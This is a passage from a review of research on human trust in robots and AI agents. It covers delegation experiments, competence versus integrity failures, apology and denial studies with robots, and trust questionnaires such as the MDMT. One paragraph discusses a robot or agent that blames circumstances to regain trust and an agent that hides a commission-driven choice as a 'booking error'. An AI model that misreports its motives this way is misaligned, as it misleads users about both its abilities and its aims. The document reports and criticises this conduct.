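If someone's opinion of the drone's capability rises by 0.5, predicted trust rises by 0.21. The same rise in *I*, the "intention" variable, which measures perceived boldness, adds only 0.09. Capability therefore seems to count more than twice as much as boldness. The positive coefficient on *I* means only that people who thought a drone bolder tended to report more trust in it. This model does not include whether they wanted it to be bold.

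The model of people's decisions does. It adds *P*, which is 1 for a person who prefers the riskier option and 0 for one who prefers the safer option. The model gives the log-odds of delegating, which is the logarithm of the chance that a person lets the drone decide divided by the chance that she takes control:

log-odds = 1.36 + 0.94*C* − 1.80*I* − 2.35*P* + 3.99*PI*

The full model also includes differences between people, scenarios and tasks, and any trust that the two beliefs leave unexplained. The calculation below sets these to zero.

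Suppose that a risk-seeking person thinks a drone is capable (*C* = 0.8) and bold (*I* = 0.8). The log-odds are 1.36 + 0.75 − 1.44 − 2.35 + 3.19 = 1.51. To turn log-odds *L* into a probability, we calculate 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)), which here gives 0.82. The other combinations work the same way:

| Person | Drone seen as bold (*I* = 0.8) | Drone seen as cautious (*I* = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-seeking (*P* = 1) | 0.82 | 0.55 |
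| Risk-averse (*P* = 0) | 0.66 | 0.85 |

One person is more likely to delegate to a drone that seems bold, while the other is less likely to. Their choices depend on whether the drone's priorities match their own, so neither boldness nor caution is good in itself. The model predicts that both people would delegate equally often at a perceived boldness of about 0.59.

A match in priorities also affected decisions more than capability did. If the risk-seeking person still thinks the drone is bold but lowers her rating of its capability from 0.8 to 0.2, her chance of delegating falls from 0.82 to 0.72. If she instead lowers her rating of its boldness by the same amount, her chance of delegating falls to 0.55. Xie and colleagues also compared models using AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra terms. Leaving out intention worsened the score by 84 points, and leaving out capability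 worsened it by 39. Replacing both beliefs with overall trust worsened it by 82, so a single trust rating is a poor guide to what people will delegate.

The rules of the game may explain why capability mattered so little. A participant could spend 3 points to choose where the drone went, but this does not seem to have made it fly any better. If she thought the drone was clumsy but expected it to go where she wanted, she had little reason to spend the points. In a game where people who took control had to fly the drone themselves, capability might well matter more, as it did for the operators in Lee and Moray's pump experiments, who compared the automation with themselves.

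The model also pools the three tasks, although *P* represents a preference for accuracy in the mapping task and for risk in the other two. The study doesn't test goodwill either, since a cautious drone doesn't care about its user more than a bold one does. The result supports the idea that trusting an agent's intentions means judging that its goals are aligned with one's own, but it leaves open whether people would also reward an agent for seeming benevolent.

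Beliefs about capability and risk did not fully explain delegation. If a person's trust was 0.2 higher than her two beliefs predicted, her odds of delegating were about 1.6 times as high. Xie and colleagues suggest that this difference reflects other influences, such as the robot's appearance or the person's own characteristics. One such characteristic could be what Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust.

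The people who thought they were playing with another person reported significantly more trust and thought their partner's choices were more like their own. But they rated their partner's capability about the same and did not delegate significantly more often (p = 0.32). A general preference for human partners had at most a modest effect on delegation once participants could watch what the partner did, though this does not prove that people delegate equally to humans and robots.

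### Why one lie can outweigh one mistake

If a drone flies into a storm and crashes, it may have misread the weather or knowingly taken a risk. The wreckage looks the same either way, but the owner needs to know which happened before she sends out another drone.

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) similarly distinguish failures that violate trust in someone's competence from those that violate trust in their integrity. They argue that people learn less about competence from a failure than from a success, because a skilled person sometimes performs badly but an unskilled one can rarely perform brilliantly. By contrast, people treat a single dishonest act as strong evidence about integrity because they assume that an honest person never cheats. They learn less from an honest act, since dishonest people also behave honestly much of the time.

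A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a manager is 90 per cent sure that an employee is competent, and gives him a task at which competent people succeed 60 per cent of the time and incompetent people 5 per cent. If he fails, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence only to 79 per cent, and one success at a similar task then raises it to 98 per cent. Now suppose she is 90 per cent sure that he is honest, and that an honest person falsifies 1 report in 100 and a dishonest person falsifies 30. One false report lowers her confidence to 23 per cent, and it would take ten honest reports to bring it back to 90 per cent.

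This is why an apology can help after a failure of competence but do harm after a failure of integrity. Someone who apologises admits guilt and implies that they will do better. After a failure of competence, the admission does little damage, because people infer little from one failure and can believe that the person will improve. After a failure of integrity, it confirms the most damaging explanation, and later good behaviour does little to change people's minds. A denial leaves room for doubt about guilt but offers no improvement. Kim and colleagues therefore predicted that apologies would work better for failures of competence and denials for failures of integrity.

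In one experiment, 200 students played managers hiring a tax accountant. They watched an interview in which the recruiter said that the applicant had understated a client's income in her last job, either deliberately or because she didn't know the tax rules. The applicant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. As predicted, an apology helped her perceived integrity and her chances of being hired more than a denial did if she was accused of ignorance, while a denial helped more if she was accused of dishonesty. This pattern did not appear in a general measure of the students' willingness to be vulnerable to her, but it did appear in that measure in a second study with 444 students.

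In the second study, the students also read an official ruling on whether the applicant was guilty. A guilty verdict damaged trust more if she had denied the charge than if she had apologised. But when the charge was deliberate dishonesty, a denial exposed as false did her almost no harm on most of the measures, including perceived integrity. Kim and colleagues call this irrational and warn that it gives guilty people a reason to lie.

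Their explanation does not apply straightforwardly to machines. People excuse a person's failure partly because he may have been tired or unmotivated. A software agent does not get tired, and if it fails on one kind of invoice, it may fail on every invoice of that kind, so a single failure can be stronger evidence about its competence than it would be about a person's. But a developer can retrain an agent overnight, so one act of cheating may be weaker evidence about the next version than it would be about a person a year later. In an online experiment with 743 observations, Zhang (2021) compared several kinds of technical failure and found that people divided competence from integrity somewhat differently when robots failed, because of the differences between people and machines.

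### A robot that breaks a promise

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, tested the same ideas with a robot. Each of 82 participants sat opposite a small humanoid robot called Echo and played ten rounds of a shooting game against it on tablets. From time to time, one player could choose either to earn extra points or to freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant's spaceship, then froze it anyway.

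Echo immediately made the act sound like either a mistake or a deliberate betrayal. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. In the fourth round, participants had their first chance to freeze Echo.

| What Echo said at once | What Echo said after the round | Participants who froze Echo at the first chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It had hit the wrong button | Apology | 14.3% |
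| It had hit the wrong button | Denial | 28.6% |
| It celebrated | Apology | 30.0% |
| It celebrated | Denial | 60.0% |

The combination of a gleeful betrayal and a denial therefore provoked the most retaliation, although with about 20 people in each group the difference between 60 and 30 per cent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that denial works better for failures of integrity. But their accountant denied an unproven accusation, so the denial could preserve doubt about whether it was true. Echo's denial could not do this, because the participant had just watched it commit the betrayal and heard it celebrate.

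The questionnaire at the end gave different results. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' trust averaged 3.54 if Echo had apologised for a mistake, compared with 2.73 if it had denied the mistake and 2.88 if it had apologised for a deliberate betrayal. Trust was slightly higher if Echo had denied a betrayal than if it had apologised for one, as Kim and colleagues would predict, but the difference was not significant.

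After Echo apologised for the betrayal, participants also agreed more strongly that it had lied to them (6.50 out of 7) than they did after it denied the betrayal (5.05), although only the denial added a new falsehood. In the apology, Echo admitted that it had promised not to freeze them and had done so anyway. This admission may have made Echo look like a worse liar because it ruled out a malfunction, which participants could still suspect after the denial.

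Sebo and colleagues suggest that the behaviour and the ratings differ because people retaliated immediately, in anger, but answered the questionnaire later, after reflection. By their second chance to freeze Echo, the betrayal no longer affected people's choices. Retaliation is also not a direct measure of trust, since a player who freezes Echo to get even may expect the same of it as one who doesn't. But her resentment is relevant to whether people treat a robot's failure as a betrayal. At least some participants did, since one reason they gave was wanting to get Echo back for lying.

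Twenty participants agreed that they had promised Echo in return that they would not freeze it. Although Echo had broken its own promise, 90 per cent of them never froze it, compared with 51.6 per cent of the other 62. Those who promised also trusted Echo more afterwards. Participants were not assigned to make promises, so those who did may have been more trusting to begin with.

### Apologising for the wrong floor

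An apology can also have opposite effects on different parts of trust. Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, showed 326 people a video of a robot guiding someone through a university building. The robot left the lift on the wrong floor, looked around and went back. Depending on the version, it apologised, explained how it could tell that it was on the wrong floor, did both, or said nothing about the mistake.

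People who heard the explanation rated the robot more capable, at 3.78 out of 5 compared with 3.60 for those who did not. The apology lowered the robot's perceived capability from 3.81 to 3.56. But it raised the robot's likeability from 3.38 to 3.67 and slightly increased people's willingness to use the robot, from 4.24 to 4.57 out of 7. The explanation had no significant effect on willingness.

People were therefore more willing to use a robot that they considered less capable. This makes sense if the robot's mistakes do little harm. Someone who ends up on the wrong floor loses a minute. Cameron and colleagues suggest that capability might matter more if the robot's errors caused real inconvenience or danger. All the effects were small, and the participants only watched someone else follow the robot.

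The apology reduced trust in the robot's competence but did not significantly change ratings of its integrity, which covered how honest, loyal and honourable it seemed. It also made people like the robot, and liking was the best predictor of willingness to use it. Surprisingly, the explanation rather than the apology made the robot seem less deceitful, perhaps because the robot showed how it had reached its conclusion.

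Other studies have staged both kinds of failure and measured which part of trust falls. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, Jelínek and Fischer (2023) had people in Denmark play a guessing game with a small robot, with a chocolate at stake. At one stage, the robot became mean or began playing against its partner. Compared with the start of the game, moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), while performance trust did not change significantly (p = 0.07). After the robot admitted its faults, expressed remorse and behaved well, overall trust rose again.

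Jelínek and Fischer discarded ten of their 24 participants because of technical problems. With only 14 left, a p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence that performance trust stayed the same, and they did not report testing whether moral trust fell by more than performance trust did. Every participant also went through the stages in the same order, and the apology came together with good behaviour, so the apology may have contributed nothing to the recovery.

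A later laboratory study, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), supports the general pattern better because it included failures of both integrity and competence. A robot's violations of integrity reduced moral trust more, while its violations of competence affected performance trust. Denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did after either kind of failure. Apologies worked better on people who were generally inclined to trust, which may be one reason studies of the same apology disagree.

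### An error or a choice

Echo's betrayal was strange, because a robot gains nothing from winning a tablet game. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) object that many experiments on robots' integrity rely on selfish or illogical behaviour like this. They think a robot is more likely to upset people by making a reasonable trade-off that those people would not have made, such as accepting more danger to finish a mission sooner.

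Kox and colleagues studied the same kind of intention as Xie and colleagues, but after something had gone wrong. In a simulated military mission, a human or robotic partner led the way and warned of danger. After the team ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Both explanations repaired perceptions of the partner's ability, but only the first also repaired perceptions of its benevolence and integrity.

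The difference is reasonable. A partner that failed to detect a threat was still trying to keep the participant safe. A partner that accepted the risk may do so again, even if it becomes more skilled. Repairing trust is desirable only if the trustee deserves it. If a participant learns that her partner puts the mission before her safety, her lower opinion of its benevolence may be accurate.

Xie and colleagues' result suggests that people will not all react the same way. A soldier who would have chosen the fast route herself has less reason to object to a robot that chose it. To test this, researchers could ask participants before the mission which route they prefer, then see whether those who prefer the fast route are quicker to forgive.

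Kox and colleagues expected people to judge humans and robots differently, with some support from earlier research. In experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues, people tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. In other work on the trolley problem, where pulling a lever would divert a runaway trolley towards fewer victims, people blamed humans for pulling the lever and robots for not pulling it. But in the simulated mission, Kox and colleagues found no differences between human and robotic partners. When a partner explains its priorities clearly, people may judge them in much the same way whether the partner is human or robotic.

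A robot's choice of explanation can therefore matter as much as whether it explains at all. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed external circumstances and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. A robot built only to win back trust would therefore always blame circumstances, whatever the real cause. Sebo and colleagues warn against such deception, since a robot that presents a choice as an error misleads people about both its abilities and its aims. For example, if an agent chose a clinic for the commission and then apologized for a "booking error", its user would look for a technical fault instead of questioning the agent's motives.

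### Promises, repairs and repeated failures

Most of these experiments involve a single failure, but a robot in a home or warehouse will fail again. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes a study in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. After three mistakes, none of these responses had fully repaired its trustworthiness. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, who ran that study, later combined 22 studies that included a robot making no attempt at repair. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that they found apologies do not always work.

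Some experiments have been more encouraging. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people helped a robot through a maze, where it made mistakes at fixed points. Justifications, promises to do better and denials each helped to restore trust.

Promises are especially risky for a robot that may fail again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed lost more trust than one that had said nothing. One explanation is that a broken promise can make a failure of competence look like a failure of integrity. A robot that drops a second cup has shown again that it is clumsy, but if it had promised not to drop another, it has also broken its word. A robot therefore shouldn't say "It won't happen again" unless somebody has fixed the fault.

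Explanations can include evidence of such a fix. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares a short explanation, in which a robot says it mixed up the room numbers, with a longer one, in which it says a smudge on its camera caused the mistake and a staff member has cleaned the lens. The longer explanation gives a customer a specific reason to expect better deliveries, and she could check it. After a failure of intentions, the equivalent explanation would be that the developer has changed what the agent is trying to achieve, which an ordinary user cannot easily check.

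Actions may repair trust better than words. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025), people worked online with a robot that repeatedly committed moral or performance violations. The robot responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation, compensation or silence. Moral violations harmed moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than performance violations did. Compensation was the most effective response, increasing trust and willingness while reducing discomfort. It makes up for some of the loss even if the person doubts the robot's sincerity, but it does not by itself show that the robot will stop. A company could find it cheaper to compensate the customers who notice that its booking agent is biased than to change the agent.

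After a failure of competence, the most relevant action is to do the job properly. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* found that people reported significantly more trust in a robot that tried to repair its error, even imperfectly, than in one that did nothing. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apology after a scripted failure strongly improved ratings of how it communicated, but only partly restored ratings of its competence. The study recommends that robots combine apologies with corrective action, and that robots that provide information show evidence for their answers, such as a photograph of the workspace.

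After a failure, people's willingness to rely on a helper may recover more slowly than their opinion of it. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) had participants build block structures with help from either a person or a robot. The helper made a mistake, then apologised, explained the error and promised to do better. Participants trusted the robot less at first, but the person's mistake caused a sharper fall in trust. This goes against the common idea that people forgive machines less easily because they expect them to be perfect. Trust in the robot then returned to its original level, but trust in the person did not quite do so.

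Trust in the robot started lower, so its full recovery doesn't mean that people ended up trusting the robot more than the person. In Guo's experiment, perceptions of the robot's benevolence improved over time and came closer to those of the person, while perceptions of competence fell and recovered similarly for both. But after the apology, the gap in willingness to rely on the two helpers widened again. Averaging the ratings would have hidden these differences, and someone who looked only at participants' beliefs about the robot would have overestimated how willing they were to depend on it.

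## Measuring trust: questionnaires and behaviour

Guo could see that people's willingness to depend on a robot lagged behind their opinion of it only because the experiment measured the two separately, which many studies don't do. Razin and Feigh (2023) reviewed questionnaires on trust in automation and robots in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* and found that researchers treat trust as an attitude, a belief, an expectation, a judgement, a willingness, a kind of confidence or reliance itself. Readers therefore need to see the questions behind a trust score to know what it means.

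Under these definitions, ratings of a machine's competence or honesty measure a person's grounds for trusting it. Questions about what the person would let the machine do measure trust as Mayer and colleagues define it. Delegating to the machine or following its advice is behaviour.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether nurses trust a robot that delivers medicines. To measure the nurses' grounds for trust, it could ask them to rate from 0 to 7 how "skilled" and how "principled" the robot is. To measure their willingness to rely on the robot, it could adapt a question from Mayer and James Davis (1999), who asked employees whether they would be comfortable giving top management a task that was critical to them, even if they could not monitor what management did. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues used versions of Mayer and Davis's willingness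 items adapted for robots. To measure behaviour, the hospital could count how often nurses send the robot with urgent medicines that they could have carried themselves.

A nurse might rate a robot as highly skilled, say that she would never leave it alone with a critical task, and still send it on forty errands a day because the ward is short of staff. A researcher who called all three results "trust" would have to report that the nurse trusts the robot both a lot and very little.

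Some questions are harder to classify as measuring trust or its results. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I would follow the system's recommendation", and treated the answer as a result of trust. On Mayer and colleagues' definition, agreement is close to trust itself if a bad recommendation could hurt the person, but not if she has nothing to lose.

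Asking people "Do you trust this robot?" measures whatever each of them means by "trust". In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT*, Malle and Ullman (2023) think that a single question may be enough if it specifies what the robot is supposed to do. They built their longer questionnaire for cases where a researcher can't specify this in advance.

### How Malle and Ullman built the MDMT

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is a list of short descriptions, such as "skilled" and "principled", that people apply to a robot or a person. According to *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)*, an entry in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires, the scale's makers define trust as accepting vulnerability because of what one expects from the other party's performance, morality or both. Malle and Ullman also call the MDMT a measure of perceived trustworthiness,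 which is more accurate because every item describes the trustee and none measures the respondent's willingness to be vulnerable.

Malle and Ullman started with 62 words and phrases from the scientific literature and a thesaurus. Participants placed each one on a line between "capacity trust" (trusting an agent to be capable of a task) and "personal trust" (trusting it not to put them at risk). The researchers expected the words to form two groups. They analysed the ratings with principal components analysis, a method that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, and found four groups: capable, reliable, ethical and sincere.

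The researchers then asked people to sort 32 trust-related words and five unrelated ones into bins for a reliable, a capable, a sincere and an ethical person, with a fifth bin for anything else. Between 51 and 88 per cent of participants agreed on where the top words in each bin belonged. Korpan (2024), in *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust*, explains that the researchers kept the best three words for each dimension and added a fourth that seemed to fit, which gave 16 items.

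That sorting task could confirm the four dimensions but was unlikely to reveal a fifth, because the bins already had labels. For his dissertation, Ullman therefore ran another, in which 92 people sorted 41 terms, now including signs of benevolence such as "kind" and "shows goodwill", into between two and six groups of their own. Three quarters made at least four groups, although fewer would have been less work. When he asked them to name the groups, the most common names included "moral" (30 people), "competent" (29), "honest" (28), "dependable" (23) and "caring" (21). The second version of the MDMT has 20 items, four for each of five dimensions.

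| Broad factor | First version, 16 items | Second version, 20 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance trust (also called capacity trust) | Reliable, Capable | Reliable, Competent |
| Moral trust | Ethical, Sincere | Ethical, Transparent, Benevolent |

The second version covers all three qualities that Mayer and colleagues name. Its performance items correspond to ability, its ethical and transparent items roughly to integrity, and its benevolent items to benevolence.

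### Five dimensions or two

Sorting words shows that people understand the difference between "reliable" and "capable". It doesn't show that they judge a robot's reliability and capability separately. Ullman and Malle (2019), in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, tested this with the first version and 798 people online, of whom they kept 759 for the analysis. Each participant read about a robot at work in an airport, a bar, a nuclear facility or an aeroplane, and rated it on all 16 items. The participant then read that the robot's behaviour had changed for better or worse in one respect, and rated it again. The airport robot, which chose suspicious travellers for body searches, changed in these ways:

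| Dimension | At first | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | Completes its task 7 times in 10 | 10 times in 10 | 4 times in 10 |
| Capable | Selects travellers | Does so by itself | Does so only when a supervisor prompts it |
| Ethical | Follows most of the airport's procedures | Follows all of them | Disregards them |
| Sincere | Selects travellers | Gives the reason | Does not give the real reason |

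Ratings on every subscale rose after good changes and fell after bad ones. The direction of the change accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in how far the Reliable ratings moved, 39 per cent for Capable, and 17 per cent each for Ethical and Sincere. When people read that the robot had become less reliable, they lowered other ratings as well as those of its reliability. The Reliable and Capable ratings moved together, and so did the Ethical and Sincere ratings. A principal components analysis of the changes found two groups of eight items, which matched performance trust and moral trust.

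The stories may be partly responsible. The changes meant to alter capability and sincerity had little effect on any rating. A robot that waits for a supervisor's prompt is less independent, but it may choose travellers just as well. Readers also had some reason to lower both kinds of rating for a robot that disregards procedures, since it might be unprincipled or broken. Ullman and Malle claim only partial support for a multidimensional view of trust, and note that even the two broad factors behaved quite similarly.

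Other studies with the MDMT have had similar results. Malle and Ullman report that correlations between its subscales are often above 0.50, and that principal components analysis typically yields only two factors. They reply that people may distinguish more qualities in general than they do when judging any one agent. A woman may know that a punctual plumber is not always skilful, but if the only plumber she has hired was both, her ratings of him won't show that she knows it. Ratings of two qualities may correlate because the qualities went together in what people saw of the agent, or because a good general impression raised every rating.

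On its own, this reply would be too convenient, because it could be used to defend any number of dimensions. A fairer test is to give people evidence about one quality and see whether ratings on the matching subscale change most. Malle and Ullman say that this happened in the last study of Ullman's dissertation. Information about an agent's kindness changed the Benevolence ratings more than it changed the others, and the Benevolence ratings changed more in response to kindness than to information about reliability or sincerity. *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman, 2021) reports that the tests covered both robots and people. The data from most studies, then, will probably support only two scores, but five are worth having when participants learn something specific about what the robot is like.

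### Moral questions about machines

People can rate the sincerity of a robot vacuum cleaner on a questionnaire even if they think the question makes no sense. To see how common this problem is, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues let people mark items as not applicable. They first described a fire evacuation with a robot that did not look human. Participants marked several items, such as "This robot is principled", as not applicable to this robot or to robots in general. When the scenario was instead a game with a humanoid robot, the rates of these answers changed, even for items that people had called inapplicable to robots in general. People's ideas about robots in general therefore seem to depend on which robot they have in mind.

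Without such an option, people can give the same score for different reasons. One man gives his vacuum cleaner 0 for sincerity because he suspects that it sends maps of his home to advertisers. His neighbour gives hers 0 because she thinks a vacuum cleaner cannot be sincere or insincere. A third person gives his 6 because he takes "sincere" to mean that the battery light is accurate, so he is rating reliability. The three scores average 2, which doesn't reflect any of their opinions.

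The objection is that people express moral opinions about machines partly because researchers ask for them. This is a strong reason not to treat an average score as a measure of how strongly people hold those opinions, but a weaker reason to doubt experiments that compare conditions. Ullman and Malle's participants lowered their moral ratings after reading that a robot disregarded procedures, so their answers depended on the robot's reported behaviour, even if few would have called it "unprincipled" without a prompt.

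The MDMT deals with the problem by adding a "Does Not Fit" option to every item. Under the instructions in Ullman and Malle's *MDMT* (2019), researchers treat this answer as missing and average the remaining ratings. Malle and Ullman report that people choose it more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items.

Letting people answer "Does Not Fit" is better than forcing them to give a rating, but it makes averages harder to compare. Suppose that 100 people consider a warehouse robot. Forty rate it on the moral items, averaging 5, and sixty answer "Does Not Fit" to all of them. The manufacturer then gives the robot a face. The forty don't change their ratings, but thirty of the others now rate it too, averaging 3. The average falls from 5 to (40 × 5 + 30 × 3) / 70 = 4.1, although nobody has lowered a rating. A researcher should report how many people chose "Does Not Fit" alongside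 the average, and base any comparison over time on people who gave a rating both times.

An answer of "does not fit" is also informative. A passenger who rates his self-driving car's benevolence at 0 may think the car is working against him, and is more likely to keep his hands near the wheel than a passenger who says that "benevolent" does not fit the car.

Researchers have not settled whether robots need their own trust questionnaires. Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert, in *Old Wine in New Bottles*, argue that there is no compelling reason to prefer a measure made for one type of agent until evidence favours it. Asking the same questions about people and robots also lets researchers compare trust in the two directly. But if half the respondents say a question doesn't fit the robot, the two averages come from different groups of respondents, and the comparison is much less useful.

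### Three scales with different contents

The most widely used questionnaire, according to McGrath and colleagues, is the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) developed for automated systems. They identified words that people connect with trust and turned them into statements, which respondents rate from 1 to 7. Their paper does not define trust, and the statements cover a wide range, including "The system is reliable", "The system has integrity" and "I am familiar with the system". A person could agree with "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output" because they doubt the machine's motives or only because they doubt its calculations.

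McGrath and colleagues had 270 people read about an AI application that performed well or badly, and another 270 read about one that behaved with more or less integrity. Bad performance lowered scores on Jian and colleagues' trust scale by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, and low integrity lowered them by 1.5 to 2.5. McGrath and colleagues reasonably count this as evidence that the scale is sensitive to both, but it also means that a researcher cannot tell from a low score alone whether people doubt the machine's competence or its integrity.

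Kristin Schaefer's scale for robots, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), has 40 items that all begin "What % of the time will this robot". This wording suits endings such as "function successfully" and "have errors", but it is odd for "conscious", because it is unclear how a robot could be conscious 40 per cent of the time. The large advantage of percentages is that researchers can compare them with the robot's record. If a robot succeeds 70 per cent of the time and people say 90, they overtrust it, which a rating of 6 out of 7 would not show.

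Schaefer also made a 14-item short form. Only 11 of the items are identified in the database, and all 11 are about performance, communication or following instructions. "Tell the truth" and "protect people" appear only in the long form. A researcher who switches to the short form to save time may therefore stop measuring trust in the robot's intentions.

In 2017, Eric Chancey and colleagues adapted an older questionnaire to measure performance, process and purpose, Lee and See's three bases of trust. They used its items on perceived reliability to measure performance, its items on how well people understand the system to measure process, and its items on faith to measure purpose. The match is weakest for purpose, because a person can have great faith in a booking agent without knowing that its makers built it to earn commissions.

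Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared this scale with that of Jian and colleagues, using ratings from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments. In the experiments, an imperfect alarm helped the students to monitor a system. The analysis used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether people's answers fit a grouping that the researcher proposes and estimates how closely the groups are related. Answers on Jian and colleagues' scale fitted the expected groups of trust and distrust, and answers on Chancey and colleagues' scale fitted the expected groups of performance, process and purpose. The two scales were weakly related. Scores on Jian and colleagues' trust items predicted all three of Chancey and colleagues' factors to a small or medium extent, but scores on their distrust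 items predicted none of them.

The choice of scale could change an experiment's conclusion about whether workload affects trust. In one of the four experiments, students gave higher trust ratings on Jian and colleagues' scale when they had three tasks than when they had two, but their ratings on Chancey's scale were about the same. In another, a heavier workload lowered ratings on Chancey's scale but not on Jian and colleagues' scale.

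Yamani and colleagues conclude that trust and distrust are separate, so it may be wrong to reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all 12, as researchers often do. A person can be confident in a machine in some respects and wary of it in others. But the two may also appear separate because all the distrust items are worded negatively, and people who tend to agree with any statement will agree with those as well. The finding comes from research on simple alarms, which people have little reason to suspect of deceiving them. The scales might be related differently for an agent that could deceive them.

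A high figure for internal consistency does not settle what a scale measures. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people answer the items in similar ways. If a scale has *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, the standardised version is:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Alpha rises with the number of items, even when the items are no more closely related. With an average correlation of 0.5 between items, four items give an alpha of 0.80 and twelve give 0.92. Razin and Feigh warn that an alpha above 0.95 suggests that some items are redundant. People answered the questions on Chancey and colleagues' scale very consistently, giving an alpha of 0.97, but its scores still hardly agreed with those from the other questionnaire.

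The HRI Scale Database also rates how carefully each scale was developed, by checking the published paper for 13 development steps. Jian and colleagues' scale scores 46 per cent and Schaefer's 31 per cent. The first version of the MDMT scores 62 per cent and the second 23 per cent, largely because its paper leaves most of the details to Ullman's dissertation. According to the database's guidance, a low rating means that steps are missing or unreported, and is not a reason to avoid a scale.

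### Do people separate benevolence from integrity in AI?

Mayer and colleagues' example of the honest manager who feels no attachment to an employee depends on a difference between integrity and benevolence. People may not draw this distinction for AI systems. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults rate a chatbot on 11 items covering competence, integrity and benevolence. After allowing for measurement error, they estimated a correlation of 0.966 between integrity and benevolence, which means each accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation in the other. The two were more closely related to each other than to the questions meant to measure them, so Liu and colleagues merged them into one factor, "human-like trust", and kept competence separate as "functionality trust".

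The merger was sensible for their data, but it provides little evidence about what people could distinguish with more experience. The participants gave their ratings after reading one paragraph about a chatbot they had never used. Nothing in it could have led them to think the chatbot was honest but uncaring, or kind but dishonest.

The same experiment does support the broader distinction between competence and intentions. Half the participants read that the chatbot was American and half that it was Chinese, although everyone later talked to the same model. Those who thought it was Chinese reported less human-like trust, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while functionality trust was nearly the same in both groups. Combining the two measures into a single trust score would have obscured this difference.

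Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) group the qualities differently in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*. After a pilot survey and 68 interviews, they tested 14 statements about generative AI on 934 people. The two integrity statements grouped mainly with competence, rather than with benevolence or as a separate factor. Two of the three benevolence statements also grouped mainly with competence. Lai and colleagues removed all four and kept ten statements in three groups, which they call instrumental, relational and transparency-grounded trust.

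Integrity therefore merged with benevolence in the American study and with competence in the Chinese one. The difference may not be cultural, because the questions differed, and the Americans rated one new chatbot while the Chinese participants rated AI tools in general. Honesty and competence might merge because a user who gets a false answer from a chatbot usually can't tell whether it made a mistake or misled her, so she has little reason to rate its honesty and accuracy differently.

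Without the integrity items, the Chinese scale cannot measure whether people think AI tools are honest. Its relational items also mix caring with skill. One is about whether the tools care about the user's well-being, and another is about whether they can perform tasks such as counselling, which a tool might do well without caring about anyone.

The three transparency items ask whether respondents *would* trust AI tools more if the tools explained how they work, explained their outputs or gave sources, so a person who strongly agrees may trust the tools very little at present. Lai and colleagues average the three group scores to get overall trust. Someone who scores 4, 4 and 1 on instrumental, relational and transparency-grounded trust therefore gets the same overall score of 3 as someone who scores 2, 2 and 5, although the first person seems to trust the tools much more. Their results suggest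 that this is a real problem, because when they considered all three scores together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes. The three scores are more useful separately than as an average.

Questionnaires about AI also have to specify the trustee, because AI systems often work alongside professionals and a question about trust in "the system" would mix trust in the AI with trust in the professional. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people watch a simulated ultrasound scan in which a technician sometimes made an error. Some technicians worked with an AI assistant. The researchers asked separately about the technician's expertise, integrity and benevolence, general trust in the technician, and willingness to use the technician again. Where there was an AI, they also asked about trust in it and in the pair as a team. They combined the results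 with an earlier study of academic advisers and found that a professional's error lowered people's opinion of the professional but had comparatively little effect on their trust in the AI.

### Who chooses the questions

Factor analysis can only group the questions that people have answered, so privacy cannot appear as a dimension of trust if nobody asks about it. Korpan objects that a small and unrepresentative group has decided what to ask. Schaefer collected 156 possible items, mostly from earlier research, tested them on 159 undergraduates and had 11 specialists from military and university laboratories help shorten the list. This background may explain why one item is about whether the robot will know the difference between friend and foe. Malle and Ullman tested their terms on online workers, and in one validation study 76.5 per cent of the participants described themselves as non-Hispanic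 white.

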